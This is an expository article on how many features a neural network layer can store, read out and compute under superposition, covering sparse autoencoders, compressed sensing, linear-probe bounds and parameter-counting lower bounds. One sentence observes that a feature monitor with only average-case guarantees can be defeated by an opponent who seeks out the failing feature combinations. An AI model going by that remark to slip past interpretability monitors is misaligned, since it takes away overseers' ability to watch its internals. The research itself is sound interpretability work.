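# Complexity-Theory Limits on the Number and Interpretability of Features in Neural Networks

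## Features, superposition and two kinds of limit

A neural network consists of layers of numerical units called neurons, and it learns its behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's rules. Researchers who examine a trained language model rarely find a neuron that stands for "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog", even when the model clearly uses such properties. A leading explanation is that the model represents more properties than it has neurons, so the properties share neurons. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much memory and time a task needs, sets two kinds of limit on this arrangement. Some theorems limit how many properties a layer of a given size can hold or compute. Others concern how long it takes to find the properties or explain what the network does with them.

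### Neurons, features and directions

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer of n neurons therefore turns each input to the network into a list of n activations, which is a point in n-dimensional space. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses "neuron" only for the numbers just after the nonlinear function, but much of the theory counts every coordinate of a layer. Here, n is the number of coordinates.

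A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes, such as "this text is in French". Its value is 0 when the property is absent and positive when it is present. The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only what people can understand would exclude structures that a network might discover before people do. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal test, in which strengthening or suppressing a feature inside the network should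 change the associated behaviour. Most of the theorems avoid the problem of definition by assuming a list of features fixed in advance, which a trained model does not provide.

A feature can correspond to a direction rather than a single neuron. A direction is a fixed pattern of n weights along which the activations move when the feature is present. When several features are active, their patterns add up. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts this way. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation. Researchers can often use one direction to detect a concept or steer a model's behaviour, but they have also documented representations that no single direction describes well.

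A unit, whether a neuron or a direction, is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Few neurons fit a short description, at least in older models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a count in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7 per cent.

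Polysemantic neurons make it hard to understand a network part by part. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one connection amounts to 25, too many to consider individually. Bricken and colleagues give a more general reason for wanting monosemantic units. The space of possible activations grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so no one can survey all of it, and researchers have to understand the network through components that make sense separately. With such components, a researcher could watch for one feature while the model runs, or change one feature and predict the effect.

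### More features than neurons

Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues used the word in 2020 to describe what they saw in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. They suggested that this saves neurons and does no harm as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

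The superposition hypothesis in its present form comes from Elhage and colleagues, who trained toy networks on artificial data so that they knew the features in advance. Each network had to compress a list of feature values into a shorter list, then restore the original using the same weights in reverse followed by a ReLU. One experiment had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions in which to represent them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. The experiments show that superposition can arise in training, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries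 over to real networks.

Feature sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are active on any one input, made the difference. This is natural for text. A page of French contract law involves French and contracts, but not chess, Korean or the periodic table. From here on, n is the number of neurons in a layer, m is the number of features, and k is the largest number of features active on one input, with k much smaller than m. Elhage and colleagues instead write n for features and m for dimensions.

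The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest source for current definitions. It uses d for the number of features and m for the width. It defines a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's, and a single decoder can recover all the features to within a stated error. A decoder is any procedure that takes activations and returns feature values. The overlap condition distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. If two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features are not in superposition, and rotating back restores the original arrangement.

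Polysemantic neurons can also have causes other than superposition. Bricken and colleagues considered a single on-off neuron in a network that must predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), where four mutually exclusive features, A to D, are equally common and each determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network can narrow the next token to one option when it fires and three when it doesn't, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on A and B, two options remain in either case, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although a neuron that can only be on or off is hardly storing four features. So the many polysemantic neurons in language models do not prove superposition, which Barez and colleagues still class as a hypothesis for such models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* notes that proving it would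 require identifying more features in a layer than the layer has neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small case shows both the gain and the cost. Let m = 3 and n = 2, and give each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Elhage and colleagues give this layout as the best one for three features of equal importance and sparsity. The layer's activations are the sum of the active features' arrows. We read feature 1 by multiplying the activations entry by entry with w₁ and adding up the products. The same operation gives 1 for an arrow with itself and −½ for any two different arrows.

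| Active features | Activations | Reading of feature 1 | After ReLU | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The −0.5 in the third row is interference, the error in reading one feature caused by other active features with overlapping directions. The ReLU removes it. As long as only one feature is active, the scheme represents three features exactly in two neurons. When features 1 and 2 are both active, interference lowers the reading of feature 1 to 0.5. Feature 1 alone at half strength would give the same value, so the two cases can't be distinguished from this reading alone.

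A decoder that used both activations together could tell them apart, because as long as at most two of the three features are active, each point in the plane comes from exactly one combination of strengths. In the last row, all three features together produce the same activations as none at all, so no decoder can separate the two cases, as Shi and colleagues observe of this example.

How much these errors matter depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each of the three features is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Then about 3 per cent of inputs contain at least one feature, and only 0.03 per cent contain two or more, which is when the readings are wrong. The readings are therefore wrong on about 1 per cent of the inputs that contain a feature. If each feature is instead active on half of inputs, the readings are wrong on half of all inputs.

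### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the example the arrows were known. In a trained network nobody knows them, and researchers have to estimate them from activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train for the purpose. What goes in is a vector h of n activations, which the researchers record while the large network processes some text. An encoder multiplies h by learned weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a ReLU. This produces a list of numbers f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, usually much longer than n, in which nearly every entry is 0 on any one input. A decoder then adds up learned directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, each in proportion to its number, plus a constant vector b:

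h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The output is this approximation to h. Training reduces both the squared error of the approximation and the sum of the f's. The sum is included to keep most of the f's at 0. Penalizing the number of nonzero f's would be more direct, but, as Barez and colleagues explain, a small change in the weights almost never changes that number, so it provides no gradient to train on. Penalizing the sum also affects features that are really present, so the autoencoder tends to underestimate their strength.

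Researchers are interested mainly in the directions and which inputs activate each one, not in the approximation itself. A person or another language model looks through the inputs that strongly activate a direction and proposes a description, such as "French text". Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, training on 8 billion activation vectors and varying the number of directions from 512 to 131,072. Researchers choose this number beforehand, so it is not in itself a count of the network's features.

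They knew of more powerful methods and preferred this one partly because it is weak. Even when the directions are known, finding the exact sparse combination that produced a given activation vector is a compressed sensing problem, which is NP-hard in its exact form. They reasoned that a network is certainly not solving an NP-hard problem inside one layer, so a very strong method might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

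### Size bounds and hardness results

Theorems about features describe two different obstacles, NP-hardness and size bounds. A size bound is a theorem that a task needs at least a certain number of neurons, or bits of parameters, however the network uses them. For example, a three-digit lock has 1,000 settings, so 1,001 tenants can't each have a private code, no matter how fast a computer assigns them. Counting arguments for networks are similar. B bits of parameters can specify at most 2ᴮ different networks, so if a family of tasks requires more networks than that, some of the tasks can't be done with B bits.

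A hardness result is a theorem that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of a task, given some assumption that mathematicians believe but have not proved. With this kind of limit, the answer exists but may take too long to find.

Theorems of both kinds use big-O notation, which describes how fast a quantity grows and ignores constant factors. If every guest at a party shakes hands with every other, ten guests make 45 handshakes and twenty make 190. Doubling the guests roughly quadruples the handshakes, so the number of handshakes among g guests is O(g²). Finding a name in an alphabetical list of g names by repeatedly halving the list takes O(log g) steps, so doubling the list adds one step. O denotes an upper bound on growth, and the Greek letter Ω denotes a lower bound. Because the notation omits constant factors, a bound alone does not give the number of neurons that a particular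 model needs.

An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve. The class NP contains those where, if the answer is yes, an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* illustrates the difference with a housing office that must choose 100 of 400 students for a dormitory, given a list of pairs who must not both get in. Checking a proposed group against the list is easy, but trying every possible group is infeasible because there are more of them than atoms in the known universe.

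A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. The dormitory problem is NP-hard when the number of students, the number of places and the dean's list are arbitrary. Most computer scientists think P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so claims that an NP-hard problem has no efficient algorithm carry the condition "unless P = NP".

NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. It means that every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, but other inputs may be easy. If the dean's list has only a dozen pairs on it, the housing office can leave out one student from each pair and pick any hundred of the rest. Average-case hardness means that typical instances drawn from a stated distribution are hard, and the choice of distribution can matter a great deal. Half of all whole numbers are even, so it is often easy to find a factor of one picked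 at random. But nobody knows a method that would let an ordinary computer factor the product of two random primes of several hundred digits each in a feasible time. Cryptography depends on average-case hardness because nearly every key must be hard to break. A claim that the features of trained networks are hard to find therefore needs an average-case result, or some reason to think that training produces the hard instances.

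### The separate questions

With these terms, the question of how many features a network can have, and how far anyone can interpret them, comes apart into several.

| Task | What one wants to know | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | How many features fit into n neurons if at most k are active at once? | Size |
| Reading | How many neurons must a layer have before a given type of decoder returns the right values? | Size |
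| Computing | How many neurons or parameter bits does it take to produce m new features from old ones? | Size |
| One neuron per feature | How much larger must a network be if every neuron is monosemantic? | Size |
| Finding | Can one recover the directions from activations alone, and with how much data and time? | Both |
| Decoding | Can a layer contain features that no efficient procedure reads out? | Hardness |
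| Explaining | How long does it take to find and check a circuit, the part of a network that accounts for one behaviour? | Hardness |

The reading question is whether a layer has enough neurons for its decoder to recover the feature values. If it has too few, the decoder gives wrong values however long it runs. In the decoding question, the activations do determine the values, but it is unclear whether anyone could compute them in a reasonable time.

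## How many features a layer can store and read back

A layer can contain a feature without making it easy to read. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the features' directions add up to the activations,

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its representation direction. Linear accessibility concerns how the values come back out. Each feature has a list of n weights, its probe direction bᵢ, and the weighted sum bᵢ·x lies within a tolerance ε of zᵢ on every input under consideration. (The dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up.) A neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of just this kind, so the network can use a linearly accessible feature in a single step. Elhage and colleagues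 assumed that linear representation brings linear accessibility with it. Garg and colleagues show that accessibility can require many more neurons.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) uses Hänni and colleagues' 2024 definition, under which features are "linearly represented" if a linear readout recovers them. This is the property called accessibility above.

The direction that represents a feature can differ from the probe that reads it. Suppose two neurons represent "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.8, 0.6). Reading "cat" along its own direction also picks up 0.8 times the value of "happy". The probe (1, −4/3) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 5/3) does the reverse. Interference therefore depends on the overlap between a feature's probe and the representation directions of other features. These probes remove all interference only because there are no more features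 than neurons. Both have length 5/3, so they can amplify small errors in the activations by up to that factor.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

A layer of n neurons has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but far more if they may overlap slightly. The standard result is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which *On the distance to low-rank matrices in the maximum norm* (2023) describes as mapping any finite set of points in a high-dimensional space into a lower-dimensional one while approximately preserving the distances between them. If each of m features starts with its own neuron, the feature directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and the lemma can be applied to their tips and the origin. After the map into n dimensions, the lengths stay close to 1 and the tips stay about √2 apart, so the vectors must still be nearly perpendicular. *Waring Rank, Parameterized and Exact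 Algorithms* (2018) derives from the lemma that m directions with pairwise overlaps of at most μ fit into O(log m/μ²) dimensions.

Garg and colleagues give a short proof using random signs. Each entry of each direction is set at random to +1/√n or −1/√n, so every direction has length 1. The overlap of two directions is then the average of n random signs, which tends to be close to 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2e^(−nμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair overlaps by more than μ is less than m²e^(−nμ²/2). This bound is at most 1 once n reaches 4 ln m/μ², so at least one choice of signs must keep every overlap at or below μ.

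Reversing the argument guarantees room for e^(nμ²/4) directions in n neurons, with overlaps of up to μ. This guarantee grows exponentially with n, but it exceeds the number of perpendicular directions only in wide layers. With overlaps of up to 0.1, it is about 72 billion directions in 10,000 neurons, and doubling the neurons squares the number. In 1,000 neurons, it is only 12 directions, fewer than the 1,000 perpendicular ones that fit anyway.

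A layer can also have room for many feature directions without every feature being readable. If twenty features are active and each overlaps a probe by 0.1, their interference can add up to 2, twice the strength of the feature the probe is supposed to read. So the width a layer needs depends on k, the number of features active at once, and on the kind of decoder.

### Nonlinear decoding

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a small number of weighted sums. Its classical theorem, from work by Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho in the mid-2000s, applies directly to a layer with linear representation. There is a set of m directions in

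n = O(k log(m/k))

neurons from which a decoder can recover every combination of at most k active features exactly. The decoder is basis pursuit. Among all lists of feature values that would produce the observed activations, it selects the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With more features than neurons there are infinitely many such lists, but efficient algorithms exist for this minimization.

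Specifying which k of m features are active takes roughly k log₂(m/k) bits, so in this formula the width grows in proportion to the information the layer has to carry.

Basis pursuit is nonlinear because the value it gives one feature depends on how well other features could explain the same activations. A single neuron takes only one weighted sum, so it cannot perform basis pursuit. The method also requires a list of the feature directions, and estimating them from activations is a harder problem.

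### One weighted sum per feature

Garg and colleagues ask how many neurons a layer needs to store m features if each feature must be readable by one fixed weighted sum of the neurons' activations. The directions that store the features and the probes that read them can be chosen together, as well as possible. Every reading must be within ε of the feature's true value, on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. They prove that O(k² log m) neurons are enough at a fixed ε, and that Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)) are necessary.

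The proof that O(k² log m) neurons are enough uses each feature's representation direction as its own probe. The reading of feature i is then

aᵢ·x = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other active features. This sum is the interference. It has at most k terms, and if no two directions overlap by more than μ, it cannot exceed kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error within ε. Random signs achieve that overlap with about 4 ln m/μ² neurons, which is 4k² ln m/ε². The square appears because the overlap has to shrink in proportion to k, while the number of neurons grows with the inverse square of the overlap.

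The lower bound shows that no layout can improve much on the square, even if its probes differ from the representation directions. The proof starts from an m-by-m table whose entry in row i and column j is bᵢ·aⱼ, the response of probe i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be within ε of 1, because each feature must be readable when it alone is active. The rank of a table is the largest number of its rows such that none is a combination of the others. This table's rank is at most n, because each entry is the dot product of two vectors in n dimensions.

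An m-by-m table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere has rank m, and small changes to the zeros do not lower the rank much. Alon's *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank* begins with the easy case. If each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, the table still has full rank. The example of three features in two neurons, with arrows 120 degrees apart, just misses this condition. Each row contains a 1 and two entries of −½, whose absolute values add up to exactly 1, and the rank is 2 instead of 3.

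Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, state two bounds by Alon that cover larger off-diagonal entries in symmetric tables with 1s on the diagonal. If no off-diagonal entry exceeds μ in size, the rank is at least m/(1 + μ²(m − 1)). For the three arrows this gives 3/1.5 = 2, which is the actual rank. When μ lies between 1/√m and ½, the rank is also at least a constant times log m/(μ² log(1/μ)), which is the bound used in the proof. The table of probe responses may not be symmetric, but adding it to its mirror image makes a symmetric table and at most doubles the rank, so only the constant changes.

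Applied to the whole table, the rank bound shows only that at least one probe responds too strongly to a feature other than its own. A single response only slightly above ε/k causes little error. To get a contradiction, Garg and colleagues need k features that all shift the same probe's output in the same direction. Here is the argument with m = 1,000,000 and k = 20.

1. Link two features if the probe of either one responds to the other by more than ε/k. Now take any group of m/(4k + 1) features, which is about 12,346. The rank bound also applies to the part of the table that belongs to this group, so if the layer has too few neurons, every such group contains a linked pair.
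2. Turán's theorem converts this into a minimum number of links. Suppose that among any four of the nine guests at a party, at least two know each other. Then at least nine pairs of guests must know each other, and three tables of three friends achieve this minimum. For the features, the theorem gives at least 2km links, or 40 million.
3. Each link puts at least one large entry into the table. There are 40 million large entries and a million rows, so by the pigeonhole principle some row contains at least 40 of them. At least 20 of those have the same sign.
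4. Turn on these 20 features at full strength and leave the feature that the row's probe should read turned off. The 20 responses add up to more than 20 × ε/20 = ε, although the correct reading is 0. The layer fails on this input.

The layer therefore needs enough neurons to block the first step. The formula for that number has (ε/k)² in its denominator, which produces the k², and the factor log(1/μ) in the rank bound produces the log k. Whether the true requirement includes the division by log k is an open question, but that division changes the requirement much less than replacing k with k² does.

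### How strange the directions can be

The lower bound has to allow for probes that differ from representation directions, because the difference can be extreme. Garg and colleagues give an example that starts with nearly perpendicular directions cᵢ, used as both representation directions and probes. They then add one long vector to every representation direction and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. All the representation directions now point almost the same way, as do all the probes, yet each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to its own representation direction. The readings remain accurate because the two added vectors hardly overlap with each other or with the cᵢ.

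The number of neurons still grows as k² log m, but with a larger constant. In this construction, reducing the overlap between a feature's normalized probe and representation directions to 0.1 requires added vectors of length 3 and (1 + 3)⁴ = 256 times as many neurons. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the vectors must have length close to 1 and the error is small, a feature's two directions nearly coincide and different features are nearly perpendicular.

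A sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder have different weights for the same feature, and researchers have been unsure which set gives the feature's true direction. According to Garg and colleagues, a feature has both a probe direction and a representation direction, and neither is more genuine than the other.

### A million features, twenty at a time

The table evaluates the three formulas with natural logarithms, leaving out constant factors and the tolerance ε.

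| Features m | Active at once k | Nonlinear decoder | Linear decoder, lower bound | Linear decoder, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 61 | 190 | 345 |
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 1 million | 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 355 | 2,367 | 8,289 |

With a million features and 20 active at once, the linear lower bound is almost seven times the nonlinear figure. Increasing the number of features a thousandfold from there raises the linear upper bound by only half, but doubling the number of active features quadruples it.

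The figures show how the requirements grow, but they omit constants and so are not widths for a real layer. Restoring the constants from the random-sign proof multiplies the last column by 4/ε². If every reading must be within ½ of the truth, which is just enough to distinguish a feature that is fully on from one that is off, 5,526 becomes about 88,000 neurons. At a tolerance of 0.1 it becomes 2.2 million, more than if each of the million features had its own neuron. The proof is loose, so a better layout may need fewer. Alon's explicit formula gives a lower bound of 1,597 neurons for a million directions with overlaps of at most 0.025, the value the proof uses for a tolerance of ½. This is far below 88,000. The constant in the general lower bound has no stated value, so that bound does not give a number of neurons.

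For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues also require the tolerance ε to be larger than k^1.5 × √5/√m, which is 0.2 for these values of m and k. The bound still applies to a layer that meets a stricter tolerance, because that layer also meets the looser one, but the theorem doesn't show the requirement rising further as ε falls below 0.2. Garg and colleagues consider the condition harmless because they are mainly interested in cases where k grows no faster than log m, and Shi and colleagues state the lower bound only for that range.

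### Worst-case and typical inputs

The square of k comes from an input on which all the interfering features shift the reading in the same direction. On a typical input, some would raise the reading and others would lower it. If the signs are random, the sum of twenty equal terms is usually about √20, or 4.5, times the size of one term.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, works out what this saves. He draws the directions at random and considers a set of active features that was fixed without reference to them. Without noise, all m readings are then within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

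n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This is O(k log m), so the number of neurons needed for linear decoding grows with k as it does for basis pursuit. For a million features, 20 active, a tolerance of ½ and a failure chance of 1 per cent, the formula gives about 3,060 neurons, compared with 88,000 for the guarantee that covers every input. Vompa also ran simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 neurons, using 40,000 trials for each setting. When failures were rare, their frequency closely matched the prediction from a Gaussian approximation of the interference.

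The two results are compatible because Vompa's guarantee applies to each set of features separately. There are about 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features out of a million, so a layer can work for nearly all of these combinations and still fail on a great many. That is good enough for learning what a model usually represents, but not for a monitor that has to work against an opponent, who could look for the combinations that fail.

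Treating a network's feature directions as random is also an assumption. Features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. Their interference helps on ordinary text, because the presence of one makes the other more likely, but it doesn't help with an unusual combination such as Christmas in July. Vompa describes the connection between his theorem and real language models as speculative, since nothing guarantees that training spreads directions evenly.

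The theorems also treat k as a fixed maximum, but the number of active features varies from one text to the next. Suppose each of a million features is active independently with a probability of 20 in a million. The average is then 20, but about one input in 40,000 has more than 40. By the k² formula, a guarantee for up to 40 active features takes four times as many neurons as a guarantee for up to 20. Real features are not independent, so inputs with more than 40 may be more common. Training seems to depend more on the average. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines toy models that represent only some of their features when the layer is narrow and all of them when it is wide. It finds that the width at which this changes rises with the average number of active features.

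### Whether a ReLU helps

The probes so far have no ReLU and no bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum. A neuron also often needs only to detect whether a feature is present, not to measure its strength. Garg and colleagues show that adding a ReLU and a bias, and requiring only detection, does not avoid the lower bound. Suppose every feature is either on or off, and a probe is correct if its output is positive exactly when its feature is on. For k below √m, the layer still needs Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)) neurons. This is because ReLU(bᵢ·x + c) is positive exactly when bᵢ·x is greater than −c, so the ReLU and bias only set a threshold on the same weighted sum. Any other increasing function does the same. If interference gives an input without the feature a larger weighted sum than an input with it, no threshold can classify both correctly.

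An example from Shi and colleagues seems to contradict this. They store two on-off features in a single neuron, where one raises the activation and the other lowers it, so that x = z₁ − z₂. A ReLU decoder reads feature 1 as ReLU(x) and feature 2 as ReLU(−x). If each feature is active independently with probability p, this decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder explains exactly half of the variance, however rare the features are.

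With p = 0.01, the readings of feature 1 are as follows.

| Active features | Share of inputs | x | True value | Best linear reading | ReLU reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | −0.49 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.01% | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

A steeper slope would bring the linear decoder's reading in the second row closer to 1, but it would make the reading in the third row more negative. The slope that minimizes squared error is a compromise between the two. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it can use the full slope. That is why the ReLU explains 99 per cent of the variance and the linear decoder 50.

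However, the linear reading and the ReLU detect features equally well. A threshold of 0.25 on the linear reading gives the right answer in the first three rows, as the ReLU does, and both fail in the last. The share of variance is an average, so a failure on one input in 10,000 hardly affects it. Garg and colleagues instead require correct answers on every input with up to k active features. For k = 2, this includes the last row, where every decoder fails because the activation is the same as when no feature is active. The ReLU therefore makes the values more accurate on average, but it does not let a layer hold substantially more features that a threshold can detect on every allowed input.

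The example shows that linear probes can mislead interpretability researchers. If a linear probe explained only half of a feature's variance, they might conclude that the model represents the feature poorly, even though a single ReLU would recover it almost perfectly.

A decoder that takes several steps can do more than a ReLU. Vompa points out that the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder takes only one step, so the limits of linear decoding apply to it. He compared such encoders with iterative ones, which estimate some features, subtract their contribution and look again at what remains. Replacing activations in the language model Qwen3-4B with each autoencoder's approximation raised the model's prediction error by 0.100 with the one-step encoder and 0.041 with matching pursuit, which picks out one feature at a time. Another iterative method, which adjusts all the estimates together,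 did slightly better than the one-step encoder after four rounds (0.098) and worse after sixteen (0.132). More computation in the decoder can therefore help, but not reliably. The test also can't isolate the effect of decoding, because each autoencoder learned its own directions.

### Finite precision

All these bounds count neurons and treat activations as exact real numbers. Unless the decoder is restricted, the number of neurons does little to limit how many features a layer can store. One neuron of unlimited precision could store a million on-off features as the digits of a decimal such as 0.01001…, and a decoder that reads the digits would recover all of them.

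Real activations have limited precision. Shi and colleagues note that if each activation lies between −R and R and its possible values are at least δ apart, then n neurons can distinguish at most (1 + 2R/δ)ⁿ states. At 255 values per neuron, or about 8 bits, distinguishing the 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of 20 active features takes at least 43 neurons. If neurons can only be on or off, it takes 338. So with 8-bit activations, linear decoding fails long before the layer reaches its raw storage capacity.

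A code that gets close to that capacity tends to be fragile. For example, a layer could use 20 neurons and let each hold the number of one active feature, from 1 to a million. An error of one part in a million would then turn "French text" into the next feature on the list. Under linear representation, a small error in the activations causes only a small error in the readings. If each activation is rounded to the nearest multiple of δ and the rounding errors are independent, the reading from a probe of length 1 is typically off by about 0.3δ, however many neurons there are. Long probes, such as those in the "cat" and "happy" example, magnify the rounding error in proportion to their length. Vompa shows that the noise per neuron that his guarantee tolerates shrinks only as 1/√(log m). But noise and interference use up the same tolerance, so a layer that is already crowded with features can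 tolerate less rounding.

Even if any one of a million features can be read from a layer, the next layer cannot extract them all separately because, as Garg and colleagues point out, it has only as many probes as neurons. It has to combine the features into new ones, and a layer can compute far fewer new features than it can store.

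## How many features a network can compute

To compute a new feature, a network needs weights that determine which old features produce it, which storing a feature does not require. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024; revised version at ICLR 2026) gives the first lower bounds for computing in superposition, which means producing new features from old ones with fewer neurons than features. For the tasks the paper considers, computing m features takes on the order of m log m bits of parameters. With square weight matrices, this amounts to about √(m log m) neurons per layer, while storing the same features can take as few as O(log m) neurons.

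### One architecture and many functions

The bounds concern an architecture, not a single trained network. Engineers choose the number of layers, their width and the activation function before training, which then sets the weights. If we write the weights as a string of bits, the architecture is a fixed procedure T that takes this parameter string and an input and returns an output. Different strings make T compute different functions. Adler and Shavit call T a parameter driven algorithm. It can have any depth and activation function, and it need not be a neural network.

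They study two families of functions. One is the permutation problem, in which each of m input features must activate a different one of m output features. For example, a network that maps countries to capitals activates "Paris" for "France" and "Tokyo" for "Japan". Each function in the family is one way to pair all the inputs with outputs. Three countries and three capitals can be paired in six ways, and m inputs and m outputs in m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 ways. The architecture must be able to implement every pairing, including those that match France with Tokyo, given a suitable parameter string for each.

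In the pairwise-AND problem, each of the m output features is the logical AND of two input features. For example, "French" and "contract law" might produce "French contract law". A list that assigns a pair of input features to each output defines one function in this family.

### Counting the tables

Suppose first that T gives the right answer on every input. Two different tables must then have different parameter strings, because the same string always produces the same outputs. There are 2ᴮ strings of B bits, so an architecture with B parameter bits can implement all m! tables only if

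B ≥ log₂(m!).

For three features this is log₂ 6, or about 2.6, so two bits are too few. At least half of the factors in m! are m/2 or larger, so m! is at least (m/2)^(m/2) and its logarithm is at least (m/2) log₂(m/2), which is Ω(m log m). Stirling's formula gives a more accurate value of about m log₂ m − 1.44m. For a million features, that is 19.9 million minus 1.4 million, or about 18.5 million bits. A table listing the address of each input's partner would take about 20 bits per input, and slightly fewer are enough because no two inputs share a partner.

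Some tables have much shorter descriptions. If T has the rule "each feature activates the next one on the list" built in, a single bit could select that table. But there are so few short strings that, whatever rules T has built in, fewer than one table in a thousand can have a description at least 11 bits shorter than log₂(m!).

The same count works for pairwise ANDs. Suppose m different pairs of input features are fixed, and only the order of their ANDs in the output can vary. Each of m test inputs activates just the two features of one pair, so exactly one AND is true, and the order determines which output should represent it. This is the permutation problem again, with pairs instead of single features. There are m! orders, so the network needs log₂(m!) bits.

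### Allowing for errors

Real networks make mistakes. If the mistakes are random and each answer is more likely right than wrong, the bound stays the same, because one can run the network several times and take the most common answer. The case is harder when the network is always wrong on the same inputs. Let ε < ½ be the largest fraction of inputs on which it may be wrong.

Simple counting no longer works when a network may be wrong on some inputs. If the functions in a family differ on only one input, a single network with no adjustable parameters can compute all of them correctly on every other input. Adler and Shavit therefore count only functions that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. A network that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs is then closer to its target function than to any other function they count.

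Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose there are four inputs and the network may get one wrong. The tables 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123 list the partners of inputs 1 to 4 in order, and any two of them differ in all four places. If the network returns 2344, the intended table must be 2341, because the other three each differ from 2344 in at least three places. The four tables therefore still need four different parameter strings, even with one error allowed.

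It remains to show that a long list of such tables exists. One can build it greedily:

1. Put any permutation on the list.
2. Cross out every permutation that differs from it on at most 2εm inputs. To make one of these, choose 2εm inputs and rearrange their partners. There are at most m!/((1 − 2ε)m)! ways to do this.
3. Pick any permutation that remains, and repeat until none is left.

Each round uses up at most m!/((1 − 2ε)m)! of the m! permutations, so the list has at least ((1 − 2ε)m)! entries. Allowing errors therefore has the same effect on the bound as multiplying m by 1 − 2ε. For any fixed ε below ½, the bound is still Ω(m log m) bits.

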